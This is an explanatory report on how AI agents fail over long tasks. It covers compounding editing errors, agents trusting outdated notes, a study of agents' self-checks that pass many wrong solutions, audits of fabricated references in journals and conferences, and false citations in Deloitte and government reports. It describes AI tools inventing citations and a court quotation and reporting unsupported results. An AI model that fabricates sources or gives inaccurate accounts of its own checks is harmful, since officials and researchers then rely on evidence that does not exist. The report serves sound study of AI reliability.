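The test is harsher than ordinary office work because nobody looked at the document between edits, but easier because every instruction was complete and clear. The scores also depend on how the researchers weighted the parts of each document, so a score of 75% does not mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft Research published a clarification in May 2026, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes the study as a controlled evaluation of how well models preserve information. The scores do not measure the share of real documents that models ruin.

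### Why the formula misleads

The editing results can be used to test the formula. GPT-5.4 had a large failure in the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. If each round trip carried that same chance of a large failure, independent of the others, only 22% of runs would get through ten without one (0.861 to the tenth power). The actual figure was about 45%.

The likely reason is that some documents are much harder than others, so the failures cluster in particular runs. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and produce no errors, and the other half have an error rate of 4% per step. Over 50 steps, all the easy runs and 13% of the hard ones are free of errors. That makes 56% overall, compared with 36% if every task had the average error rate of 2%. The agent makes as many errors in total, but they are concentrated in fewer reports. A ministry that tried the agent only on an easy topic would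 underestimate its error rate on a hard one.

Short tests can mislead for the same reason. GPT-5 and another model, Kimi K2.5, scored nearly the same after two edits (91.5% and 91.1%), but after 20 edits GPT-5 scored 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1%.

Errors also cause other errors. If the agent in the grass-strip example writes in its notes that strips work all year round, it may later discard a winter study as an outlier, recommend the strips for winter flooding and calculate the annual benefit from the summer figure. One misreading has then led to three more errors, and the formula does not account for this dependence.

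Two recent experiments suggest that agents rely heavily on what they find in their notes. In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), researchers gave models some evidence along with an outdated conclusion from earlier work. When no current note contradicted the conclusion, every model followed it between 69% and 97% of the time, even though the underlying evidence was available. When a current note was also present, the stronger models mostly ignored the outdated one.

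*Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models from six companies. After the researchers corrupted entries in the agents' stored memory, performance fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. Outdated entries did the most harm, and entries that conflicted with each other did the least. The experiment's automatic scoring has not been independently validated, so the exact figures are uncertain. But both experiments suggest that an error is most dangerous when nothing else in the notes contradicts it, because a contradiction gives the agent a reason to check again.

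Other errors do no harm. If an agent misspells an author's name or gives a trial's start date as 2014 instead of 2015, the run contains an error, but the ministry's decision will be the same. The chance of an error-free run is therefore lower than the chance of a usable report.

Later steps can also correct earlier ones. In the alarm experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, a test on a second model seemed to reverse the agent's main finding. The agent spot-checked its statistics, found a mistake and kept the original finding. Such corrections make long runs safer than the formula implies, but only when agents notice their mistakes and know how to fix them.

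### How well agents check their own work

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well ten agents notice and fix their mistakes. The agents worked in a terminal, a window for controlling a computer by typing commands. Each agent made three attempts at each of 89 tasks, such as completing a mathematical proof in a form that software can check.

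Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent's first complete solution was right, what the agent's own checks showed, and whether the final solution was right. Three language models read the record of each run and found when the agent first had a complete solution it could have submitted. The researchers then recreated that solution on a fresh system and ran the official test on it. The agents could not see the result.

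They used seven measures. The averages and ranges are for the ten agents.

| Measure | Definition | Average | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification trigger rate | Of complete first solutions, the share that the agent checked | 99.5% | 98–100% |
| Verification outcome rate | Of attempted checks, the share that gave a usable result | 99.4% | 99–100% |
| Error detection rate | Of wrong first solutions, the share in which the check exposed an error | 61.4% | 49–72% |
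| Error-signal precision | Of solutions in which the check exposed an error, the share that were actually wrong | 92.7% | 85–99% |
| Correct pass rate | Of correct first solutions, the share that passed the check | 90.3% | 87–93% |
| Verification pass reliability | Of solutions that passed the check, the share that were actually correct | 51.5% | 30–67% |
| Repair success rate | Of wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error, the share that the agent had put right by the end | 49.4% | 24–76% |

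Agents almost always checked their work, and when a check flagged an error, there usually was one. The checks passed 90% of correct solutions, but they missed so many errors that only about half of the solutions that passed were correct.

The two figures are compatible because most first solutions were wrong. Out of 100, about 32 were right and 68 were wrong. About 29 of the right ones passed the checks. The checks exposed errors in about 42 of the wrong ones, and the other 26 passed or gave no usable result. If an agent's first drafts are usually wrong, even a fairly good check will pass many bad ones.

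Many checks were also narrow. Luo and colleagues counted any active attempt to gather evidence about the solution as a check, including looking to see whether the required file existed. Passing a check like that tells an agent almost nothing about whether the file's contents are correct. In an evidence review, the equivalent would be confirming that every link in a report opens.

The average detection and repair rates together suggest that agents caught and fixed about 30% of their wrong first solutions. The earlier calculation assumed that they repair half of their errors. At 30%, the chance of completing 50 steps with no unrepaired error falls from 61% to about 50%. This estimate is rough because Luo and colleagues measured complete solutions, not single steps, and counted only the first round of checks as detection. Agents fixed more errors later, and accuracy rose from 31.9% for first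 solutions to 57.3% for final ones.

The measurements depend partly on the language models that labeled the records. In a sample of 20 runs reviewed by people, the three models' labels were fully correct between 77% and 87% of the time. Luo and colleagues reduced the effect of individual mistakes by taking a majority vote.

These agents could probably check their work more easily than an agent reviewing evidence could. In the proof task, the software rejected a faulty proof and pointed to the line where it failed. The agent corrected the line, reran the software and got a valid proof. No such software can reject a review that leaves out three contrary trials. Detection rates from terminal tasks may be higher than those for inference errors in policy work, although none of these studies measured that directly.

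### Newer models

Error rates go out of date quickly. The version of GPT-4o that Laban and colleagues tested, released in November 2024, scored 14.7% after 20 edits. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 71.5% on the same test. Quoting the GPT-4o result as typical of current models would greatly exaggerate the problem, and the GPT-5.4 result will become outdated too.

Luo and colleagues compared two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models at the same sizes. From Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.6-27B, final accuracy rose from 46.4% to 56.9%, and the share of detected errors that the agent repaired rose from 32.7% to 55.0%. A second pair improved less, with the share repaired rising from 25.4% to 30.6%. Error detection got slightly worse in both pairs.

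Stronger models also detected a smaller share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 caught 49.6% of its wrong first solutions, compared with 69.8% for the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.5 may not be worse at checking, because it got far more solutions right the first time (49.2% against 12.0%) and its remaining mistakes were probably harder to spot. Its higher accuracy and lower detection rate nearly offset each other, so for both models about a quarter of all first solutions were wrong and got through the first check. For the other eight models, the figure was between roughly 21% and 30%.

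Better training may help with this. Luo and colleagues let three smaller Qwen models attempt tasks, had a stronger model check and repair the attempts, and then trained the smaller models on the corrections. The smaller models' accuracy on the terminal tasks rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. More reasoning also helped the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. In trial runs with reasoning turned off, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote worse papers. The researchers plan to repeat their experiments with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

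As models improve, their remaining errors may become harder for people to notice. In more than half of Qwen3.5-9B's failures on the terminal tasks, a check had exposed an error that the agent could not fix. For GPT-5.5, the share was under a third, so most of its failures came without a warning from its first checks. Laban and colleagues found a similar shift in document editing. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading models mostly kept it but got it wrong. An official is more likely to notice that a table has lost ten rows than that one number in a complete table has changed.

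## Fabricated references in the scientific literature

Journals, preprint sites and conferences have published thousands of references to works that do not exist. Three audits found steep increases between 2023 and early 2026. Their estimates differ widely because they count different things, and none shows how many references came from AI agents.

### What the audits counted

The most cautious count covers biomedicine. Maxim Topaz's group at Columbia University, which also ran the test of 26 models described earlier, published it in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains the method. Software compared each reference with the PubMed or Crossref record for its identification number. When the two didn't match, the software filtered out likely false alarms and searched four bibliographic indexes for the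 rest. The group counted a reference as fabricated if no index contained it.

The audit covered 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The software's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged may be real. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. By 2025 the rate had reached one in 458, and over the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

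The audit also found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026, up from about 4 in 2023. Some press accounts present this as the number of affected papers, but Columbia Nursing's press release, *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, makes clear that it is the number of references, and one paper can contain several. The share of affected papers was one in 277, or about 36 per 10,000. The "twelvefold" rise in the headlines also refers to references, while the share of affected papers rose about tenfold.

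Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the rate of fabricated references in four collections of papers. Three of them (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) host preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical papers. The researchers searched large indexes for the titles of 111 million references. A real reference's title can be missing from the indexes for reasons such as a formatting fault or an obscure publisher, so they measured how often titles were missing before language models became popular and counted only the excess over that level. For example, if 1% of titles had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the estimated rate of fabrication would be 0.4%.

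In August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and humanities. The widely reported total of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 is an estimate for all four collections that assumes the trend up to August continued until December. The method cannot identify which references are false.

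Some press accounts also credit the journal *Nature* with finding at least one possibly fabricated reference in over 2.5% of papers from 2025, against 0.3% in 2024. The figures match those in *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), which examined 17,842 papers from three series of conferences on language processing. If the figures came from that study, they do not describe science as a whole.

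Sakai and colleagues used software to flag references whose titles had no close match in the indexes. They then checked the 2,950 flagged papers by hand, stopping at the first fabricated reference in each. They found at least one fabricated reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). Their definition of a fabricated reference is fairly broad and includes references that resemble a real paper but have at least two incorrect details, such as the authors and the page numbers.

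*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, confirmed by manual check that 30 of 464 suspicious references were fabricated. Only one flagged paper in ten contained a fabricated reference, so counts that rely on automatic flags alone could be ten times too high. At SIGCSE, a symposium in that field, the number of confirmed fabrications rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

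| Audit | Papers | What it counted | Latest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Lancet* audit | 2.5 million in biomedicine | References with a PubMed number whose titles are in none of four indexes | 1 in 277 papers (early 2026) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million in four collections | The rise in unmatched titles since language models became popular | 0.21% to 1.91% of references (August 2025) |
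| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 in language processing | Papers with a reference that failed a manual check | 2.59% of papers (2025) |

The two larger audits' rates for PubMed Central differ by a factor of about 20, although the audits look comparable when *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) sets them side by side. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for the end of 2025. Its papers have an average of 39 references that the software could verify, so this is about 0.013% of references, compared with 0.27% in the other audit.

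Much of the gap probably comes from which references each group examined. The *Lancet* audit excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed number, as HealthDay reported. An invented paper has no PubMed record, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if it carried another paper's number. The group also didn't measure what share of all fabricated references its software caught, according to Practical Neurology.

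Zhao and colleagues' method could overcount, because anything that made real sources harder to match after 2022 would inflate the excess. They still consider their total of 146,932 a lower bound, since they checked only titles and were lenient about spelling. The *Lancet* count is a safer minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' total is better treated as a rough estimate.

### Older errors and new ones

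People made mistakes in references long before language models existed. According to CIDRAP, the *Lancet* audit cites systematic reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. As quoted, the figure doesn't separate minor slips, such as a wrong page number, from citations of sources that don't support the author's claims. Ordinary errors are still far more common than fabricated references. At the reviews' rate, a paper with 40 references would have about ten with errors, while at Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central, about one such paper in nine would contain a fabricated reference.

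A reader can usually find a real paper even if the reference gives the wrong page number. References to nonexistent works were rare in 2023 but have become more common since. Many of the papers published in 2023 were probably written before chatbots came into wide use.

Researchers mostly infer that AI caused the increase. Zhao and colleagues found more fabricated references in fields where abstracts showed more signs of machine-written language, with a correlation of 0.44, and a similar pattern among individual papers. Topaz's group also points to paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. It describes 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025 that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references. Both explanations may be right, since paper mills can use language models.

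It is harder to tell whether agents contributed to the increase. The steepest rise in fabricated references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz's group attributes the delay to the time journals take to publish, but the rise also came late on arXiv, which posts papers without waiting for peer review. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer tools, which search the web and generate citations automatically, may be responsible. Their evidence is the timing. In tests, search usually makes invented references less common, though heavier use of AI could outweigh that improvement.

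### How false references pass peer review

Topaz started the audit after a false reference got into his own work. He told CBS News that an AI app he was using to polish a paper had inserted the reference, which passed several layers of peer review before someone noticed.

Reviewers have little time to look up references. The papers that Sakai and colleagues examined had a median of 39 references, and in the busiest recent review round for those conferences, each reviewer handled about four papers. Checking every reference would have meant looking up more than 150 works. Spot checks are not much help, because 91% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two fabricated references. If one of a paper's 40 references is fabricated, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one in eight chance of checking the fabricated one.

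Many fabricated references also look plausible. In a 2025 paper on a urological surgery technique, 18 of the 30 references that the *Lancet* audit checked did not exist. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers whose names appear in fabricated references have published, on average, 68.8% more papers than those named in comparable real references. Reviewers who recognise a name may be less likely to check the reference.

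But some of the references that reviewers missed were obviously false. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list several in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. In one, the authors are "Firstname Lastname and Others", and in another they are "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang". Anyone can see that these are wrong without searching an index, so the papers' authors and reviewers probably didn't read those parts of the reference lists.

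GPTZero, which sells the software it used, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. Staff checked the flagged references by hand and published 100 that they considered machine-made, from 53 papers (51 elsewhere on the page). Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 using GPTZero's notes. He classed 66 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. In four cases, the main fault was an identifier or link that led to a different paper, which could satisfy a reviewer who clicked on it without reading the title. Ansari did the sorting alone, and another person might have classified some references differently.

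Some of the 100 references are misattributed rather than fabricated. One cites a real paper on testing language models but leaves out two of its authors, lists someone who did not write it and gives the wrong conference.

Zhao and colleagues measured how many fabricated references get past screening by arXiv and by journals. The volunteers and software that moderate arXiv do not systematically check references, but fabricated references are more than four times as common in the papers they reject as in those they accept. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv end up on the site. The researchers also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their later journal versions, and they estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The rate was lower in the highest-impact journals and higher in the lowest-impact ones, with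 no clear trend in between.

Papers with false references tend to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, the last authors on these papers had published 62.1% fewer papers by 2022 than the last authors on similar papers. Papers by single authors and small teams also had higher rates of false references.

### Whether the findings still stand

*NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) includes the full statement that the NeurIPS board gave Fortune in response to GPTZero's report. The board said that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". For example, an author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. The board added that it had told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, and that working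 out the implications would take much more effort.

At least one case fits the board's explanation. Researchers told GPTZero that a mistake had occurred in generating one of the references in their paper on automated scientific discovery, and supplied the correct one. The correct reference was to a real paper with the same first author but a different title, year and identifier. The argument of the researchers' paper may be unaffected, but a reader could not have worked out which source they meant.

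GPTZero did not examine whether any paper's conclusions depended on the false references. It notes that NeurIPS treats hallucinated citations as grounds for rejecting or revoking a paper. This policy can be justified as a penalty for carelessness, whether or not the results are wrong. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties, partly because authors may have copied a false entry from a database, and would rather ask for corrections. According to The Decoder, arXiv threatens a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, including invented references.

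The board's defence is strongest for papers that report new experiments, since their main evidence is in the paper itself. A machine-learning paper that cites an invented survey in its introduction may still have correct test results. The defence is much weaker for review articles, whose evidence is the studies they cite. In the *Lancet* audit, review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types of paper. Committees that write clinical guidelines often rely on review articles.

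### The feedback loop

A false reference can also spread. Suppose a journal publishes a review of grass strips that cites the invented 2019 article on clay soils from the environment ministry example. Google Scholar creates an entry for the article from the review's reference list, with no link to a text. A student finds the entry and cites the article in a second published paper. The ministry's agent then searches for evidence on clay soils, finds both papers and cites the article again. An official who searches for the title to check it will now find an index entry and two published papers that cite it.

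There is good evidence that Google Scholar indexes fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there that match no real publication but appear in papers' reference lists. The increase occurred in all four collections they examined.

The evidence that multiple papers cite the same fabricated reference is much weaker. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent paper, "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jailbreaking method for LLMs", listed in Google Scholar and cited by at least two papers. The second paper may have copied the reference, or a language model may have invented the same title twice. Topaz says that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references his group found, and that some appear in systematic reviews, but Columbia Nursing gives no count.

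Errors in references to real papers do spread this way. Sakai and colleagues traced another case in which a database listed an OpenAI paper with the wrong details, and the mistake passed into hundreds of later citations.

The audits may also miss the false references that are copied most often. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title. A fabricated reference that enough authors had copied would therefore pass. The *Lancet* audit also used Google Scholar in its final check, so it may have missed such references too.

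Language models could also learn false references from their training data. Ansari suggests that this happened with a nonexistent paper called "Neuralrgb-d", because an earlier preprint contained the same reference. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper that cites "Neuralrgb-d" are both about a method called NFL-BA, so the preprint is probably an earlier version of the same paper, and the reference may simply have been carried over. In the test of 26 models without search, the models rarely repeated fabricated references already in print, which suggests that training data was not yet a major source of false references.

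None of these studies traced a false reference from a published paper through an agent's search and into a new document. Each step is plausible, and agents do cite pages after seeing only their titles, but how often the full sequence occurs is unknown.

The loop can also start outside a journal. An agent could have quoted the invented data in EY Canada's withdrawn report and also copied the nonexistent source from its footnotes. A search for that source's title might then have led back to the report on EY's website, where a well-known firm would have appeared to confirm that the source existed.

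Scientific indexes can mark a withdrawn paper as retracted. Government and corporate documents have no comparable system, and Zhao and colleagues expect errors in them to be more common and harder to correct, although they did not measure this.

Even in science, publishers seldom apply the system to fabricated references. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, they had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, so other authors and agents could still find those papers with no warning attached.

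## How errors got into government reports and draft policies

Between May 2025 and April 2026, outsiders found false references in documents already published by governments and public bodies in the United States, Australia, Canada, the European Union and South Africa. Most of these bodies corrected the references and kept their conclusions, and only South Africa withdrew its document.

| Document | Errors | Who found them | Response | Evidence of AI use |
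| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Make America Healthy Again" report, US | Several nonexistent studies; at least 21 dead links (522 footnotes) | Journalists | Revised version within hours | Inferred from ChatGPT markers in links |
| Deloitte report, Australia | Nonexistent works and an invented court quotation | An academic | Two revised versions and a partial refund | Admitted |
| Deloitte report, Newfoundland and Labrador | Nonexistent papers, some under real researchers' names | A local news outlet | Revised version | Admitted for a few citations |
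| Two ENISA reports, EU | 26 of 492 footnotes wrong in one report | University researchers | Admission of the errors | Admitted, according to iAfrica |
| Draft AI policy, South Africa | At least 6 of 67 references fabricated | A news outlet | Draft withdrawn | Inferred by the minister |

### Deloitte's report for Australia

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government has released many of the letters and emails. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review its Targeted Compliance Framework. The framework is a set of rules and software that penalises people on unemployment benefits who don't meet their obligations, for example by pausing their payments. DEWR wanted to know whether the software followed the law and the department's own policies.

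Deloitte used AI for two purposes, as it explained in a September 2025 letter that the Department of Finance later released. With DEWR's consent, it analysed the framework's program code with a tool based on ChatGPT. Then, shortly before delivering its work, the team used ChatGPT and an in-house chatbot called MyAssist, without telling DEWR, to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations".

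Staff gave the model their list of sources and draft citations, and asked it to complete the citations according to a style guide. This is risky because a model may make up any detail that a draft citation lacks. Nothing in the letter suggests that the model searched for the works, so these errors probably came from a chatbot, not a research agent.

The errors were easiest to stop during drafting, when the team still had the source list and could have checked the model's output against it. A book that appeared only in the output would have stood out. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, was more critical in Deloitte's letter of apology (2025), where she accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

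DEWR could have caught the errors when it reviewed the report. Three days before the report was due, an official emailed Deloitte a list of twelve "initial formatting issues", according to papers that DEWR released. Nine were broken links, so somebody at the department had tested the links, but the nonexistent books and articles had no links to test. The official gave colleagues until the next day to comment, and Deloitte one more day to make changes.

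Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after publication. One false reference attributed a book about Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Crawford confirmed that the book did not exist. A journalist at the Australian Financial Review raised the errors with DEWR and Deloitte on 22 August 2025, and Deloitte sent DEWR a list of corrections that evening.

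The list was incomplete. Five days later the journalist asked about *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on the automated welfare debt scheme known as robodebt. The report attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's order, but the order has no such paragraphs and does not contain the sentences. The report also misspelled the judge's name and, in three places, gave the case the citation of an unrelated migration case.

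DEWR's papers also include a footnote-by-footnote check made after publication. The checker marked more than 40 entries in the final report for review. Many have minor faults, such as a wrong year or a missing co-author, but the checker could not find the sources cited in about 20 of them, several of which cite the same work. The checker also missed errors, passing all six citations of an article by the welfare law scholar Terry Carney although one placed it in the *Monash University Law Review* and the other five in the *UNSW Law Journal Forum*.

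Deloitte delivered a revised report on 26 September. DEWR published it on 3 October, before a long weekend in much of Australia (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). More corrections followed, and a third version replaced the second in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* page.

Official letters show that in September 2025 Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including tax. A department spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive, a business news site, that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the fee. iAfrica instead reports that Deloitte repaid $290,000 of the $440,000 fee. The $290,000 is probably the price of the whole contract in US dollars, which Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and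 KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) gives as $289,000.

The Deloitte partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm by December 2025, according to an unnamed source in *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The Department of Finance had written to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year, asking about the quality of the firm's work. Finance was still investigating whether Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers. If it had, DEWR could seek more money.

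### Deloitte's report for Newfoundland and Labrador

Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote a 526-page report on staffing for the health department of Newfoundland and Labrador, which is short of nurses and doctors. The government released it in May 2025. In November the Independent, a local news outlet, found that the report cited papers that did not exist (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*).

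Some of the false references named real researchers. One listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, an adjunct professor of nursing at Dalhousie University, as an author of a nonexistent paper with six other people. She had worked with only three of them. Another paper was supposedly in the *Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy*, but a search of the journal's database did not find it.

Searches like that take little time. Deloitte's staff could have done them while drafting, and the health department could have done them at the review stage. But the references were public for about six months before the Independent reported on them. The report was still on the government's website two days after the story appeared. Deloitte later reissued it with corrected citations.

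Accounts of the price also conflict. Paoli gives just under $1.6 million, paid in eight instalments, while iAfrica gives $1.2 million without naming a source. iAfrica may have converted the price into US dollars, since 1.6 million Canadian dollars was worth a little under 1.2 million US dollars at the time. Paoli's figure is the better one to use because it ultimately comes from government records, through an access-to-information request that a blogger published.

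### The American and European reports

The "Make America Healthy Again" report, produced under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was a broad assessment of children's health. Drawing on the Washington Post's reporting, HealthDay (2026) reported that at least 21 of its 522 footnotes had dead links and that several of the studies it cited did not exist. Other references named real works with the wrong authors or journals.

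The 21 dead links show that nobody tested every link just before publication. Some of the pages may have moved, so the 21 citations were not necessarily all fabricated. Testing the links during drafting would also have given staff a chance to notice "oaicite", the marker associated with ChatGPT, in some of the addresses.

The White House published a revised version within hours of the first reports. Checking 522 footnotes at five minutes each would take one person more than 43 hours. A large team could have worked faster, but there was probably too little time to read most of the sources and compare them with the text. The problem may have continued elsewhere in Kennedy's department, since a judge found in 2026 that its grant notices cited studies that appeared not to exist.

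One of the 2025 threat reports from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had a similar proportion of faulty footnotes. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a public university in Germany, found that 26 of its 492 footnotes, or about 5%, were incorrect. iAfrica, citing the magazine *Der Spiegel*, calls the footnotes "incorrect", which could mean broken links or wrong details as well as invented sources.

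Chiara Gallese, who researches AI law and data ethics, blamed ENISA's process, writing on LinkedIn that the agency had no mandatory verification step, no provenance checks and no clear rule for using AI. This is an outsider's judgement, though the errors are consistent with it. ENISA could have caught many of the errors during drafting or review by looking up each source, as the German researchers did later.

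### South Africa's draft AI policy

In April 2026, South Africa's communications department published a draft AI policy for comment. The draft proposed seven new institutions, including a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an AI Safety Institute, but TechCentral's *The AI policy that AI broke* (2026) points out that the department had no apparent controls on its own use of AI.

The department could have stopped the errors before publication by looking up the 67 sources in its bibliography, a small job compared with checking Deloitte's Australian report. At least six of the sources were fabricated, according to a letter from Article One, a civil rights group. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that Solly Malatsi, the minister, admitted that his department had missed them and called it "a major embarrassment".

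It is unclear whether all the journals in the false references exist. iAfrica says that News24, the outlet that found the errors, described several of the journals as "completely fictitious". But ABP Live reported that the journals' editors had confirmed that the articles did not exist, so those journals are presumably real. Both accounts could be right if the references named some real journals and some invented ones. Malatsi's published remarks do not resolve this. It is safe to conclude that the articles were fabricated and that at least some of the journals are real.

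Malatsi withdrew the draft and promised "consequence management" for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. TechCentral's Nkosinathi Ndlovu argues that dismissing someone would not create better controls. He is right that a replacement would face the same problem if the department still had no rule about who checks the references.

### What commissioning adds

South Africa's department wrote its own draft, so false references can get into official documents even when no consultant is involved. Hiring a consultant adds another organisation between the person who used the AI tool and the official who relies on the result. Each organisation can then assume the other has checked the sources.

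Deloitte was in a better position to check because it knew which tools it had used. It also told the Department of Finance that it had trained the whole team to review AI output against the source materials. But the task was formatting, which staff may not have thought of as research. They had supplied the sources themselves and may have expected to get the same ones back, tidied up.

DEWR knew much less. It had approved the use of AI to analyse code and had no reason to suspect that a chatbot had also completed the footnotes. Officials could send a list of broken links without controversy, but because DEWR had commissioned an independent review of its own system, challenging the evidence might have looked like interfering with the findings.

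Both the contract and the government's supplier code set general standards. In her letter to Deloitte, Rishniw wrote that the final payment depended on a report that "met professional quality standards". According to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), the supplier code covers ethical behaviour, corporate governance and business practices, and health, safety and employee welfare. Neither description mentions a duty to open each source and confirm that it supports the text, so a reviewer at either organisation could approve the report in good faith without reading any of the cited works.

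Federal contracts require suppliers to report "significant events" that could harm the government's reputation, but Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it did not think the errors qualified. The department admitted to senators that it had learned of the errors from the media, according to a press release from the Australian Greens (2025), an opposition party that has campaigned on the issue.

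Deloitte also gave its client, DEWR, an incomplete explanation of the errors. It told the Department of Finance that DEWR knew their "nature and cause". Rishniw replied that Deloitte had told DEWR about poorly transcribed citations but "at no point" about generative AI, and she asked Deloitte to correct its statement in writing. A client that doesn't know a chatbot completed the citations has less reason to suspect the rest of them or to look for invented quotations.

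A high price is not much of a safeguard either. The Canadian report cost more than the Australian one and still cited nonexistent papers. A client may even check an expensive report less carefully because it assumes the fee covers quality control. Deloitte's penalty in Australia was also modest, and the firm kept more than three-quarters of its fee.

### Whether the findings stand

Organisations caught with false references often admit the error but say their findings are still correct, much as the NeurIPS board did. This defence is valid only if other evidence supports the findings.

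Deloitte made this defence in Australia within hours of the journalist's first questions. It drafted a press statement saying that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources" and that the content of each article was accurate. In its letter to DEWR that evening, it said the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only".

The *Amato* case disproved the second claim, because the invented quotation was in the report's text. Deloitte admitted in September that its summary of the case had contained errors, but still denied that any of its changes affected the findings or recommendations. Its revised *Statement of Assurance* (2025), a shorter companion to the report, repeats this denial for its own corrections.

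The first claim is also hard to reconcile with Deloitte's list of corrections. A garbled title is plausible in some cases. For example, Crawford had co-written a chapter in a real book with the same publisher and year as the invented one, so the model may have merged the chapter and the book. But the report also cited a 2012 article by Carolyn Adams on lessons from the social security system. Deloitte replaced it with her 2014 article on the office of the Information Commissioner, which has a different title, journal and subject.

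It is unclear which works some of the false references were meant to cite. For a second nonexistent book attributed to Crawford, the checker in DEWR's papers suggested her 2017 book on the rule of law and the Australian constitution. Deloitte instead named a 2020 collection on executive power that she had co-edited. If either book could be cited without changing the sentence, the sentence probably did not depend on that source. This supports Deloitte's claim that the findings stand, but it also means the original footnote misled readers about the evidence.

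One faulty reference did accompany a recommendation. On page 35 of the report, Deloitte advised DEWR to develop an overarching strategy for building and managing its systems, and cited an article by Carney under an invented title. According to the journalist's enquiry, the real article argues against the kind of approach Deloitte cited it to support. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and "misguided". It said that Carney objected to rigid, one-size-fits-all systems, whereas its own modular design would leave room for human judgement.

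Deloitte may be right about the design. But in its reply, Deloitte defends the recommendation on its merits and does not identify a passage where Carney supports it. Correcting the title fixes the misattribution, but the claim may still be unsupported.

The original version of the companion document, DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, also has a false reference in its description of the method. It lists a review of academic literature among the work Deloitte had done, and the footnote cites Crawford's nonexistent book on Centrelink as an example. No recommendation depended on that footnote, but it was part of the evidence that Deloitte had reviewed the literature.

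The defence is strongest for the main findings about the software, such as poor documentation and undetected defects. These came from program code, internal documents and staff interviews, so false references to law books do not make them wrong. A separate report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman had also found that hundreds of suspensions of welfare payments were unlawful. But outsiders can't easily check Deloitte's findings, because the firm kept the interview records on file without publishing them.

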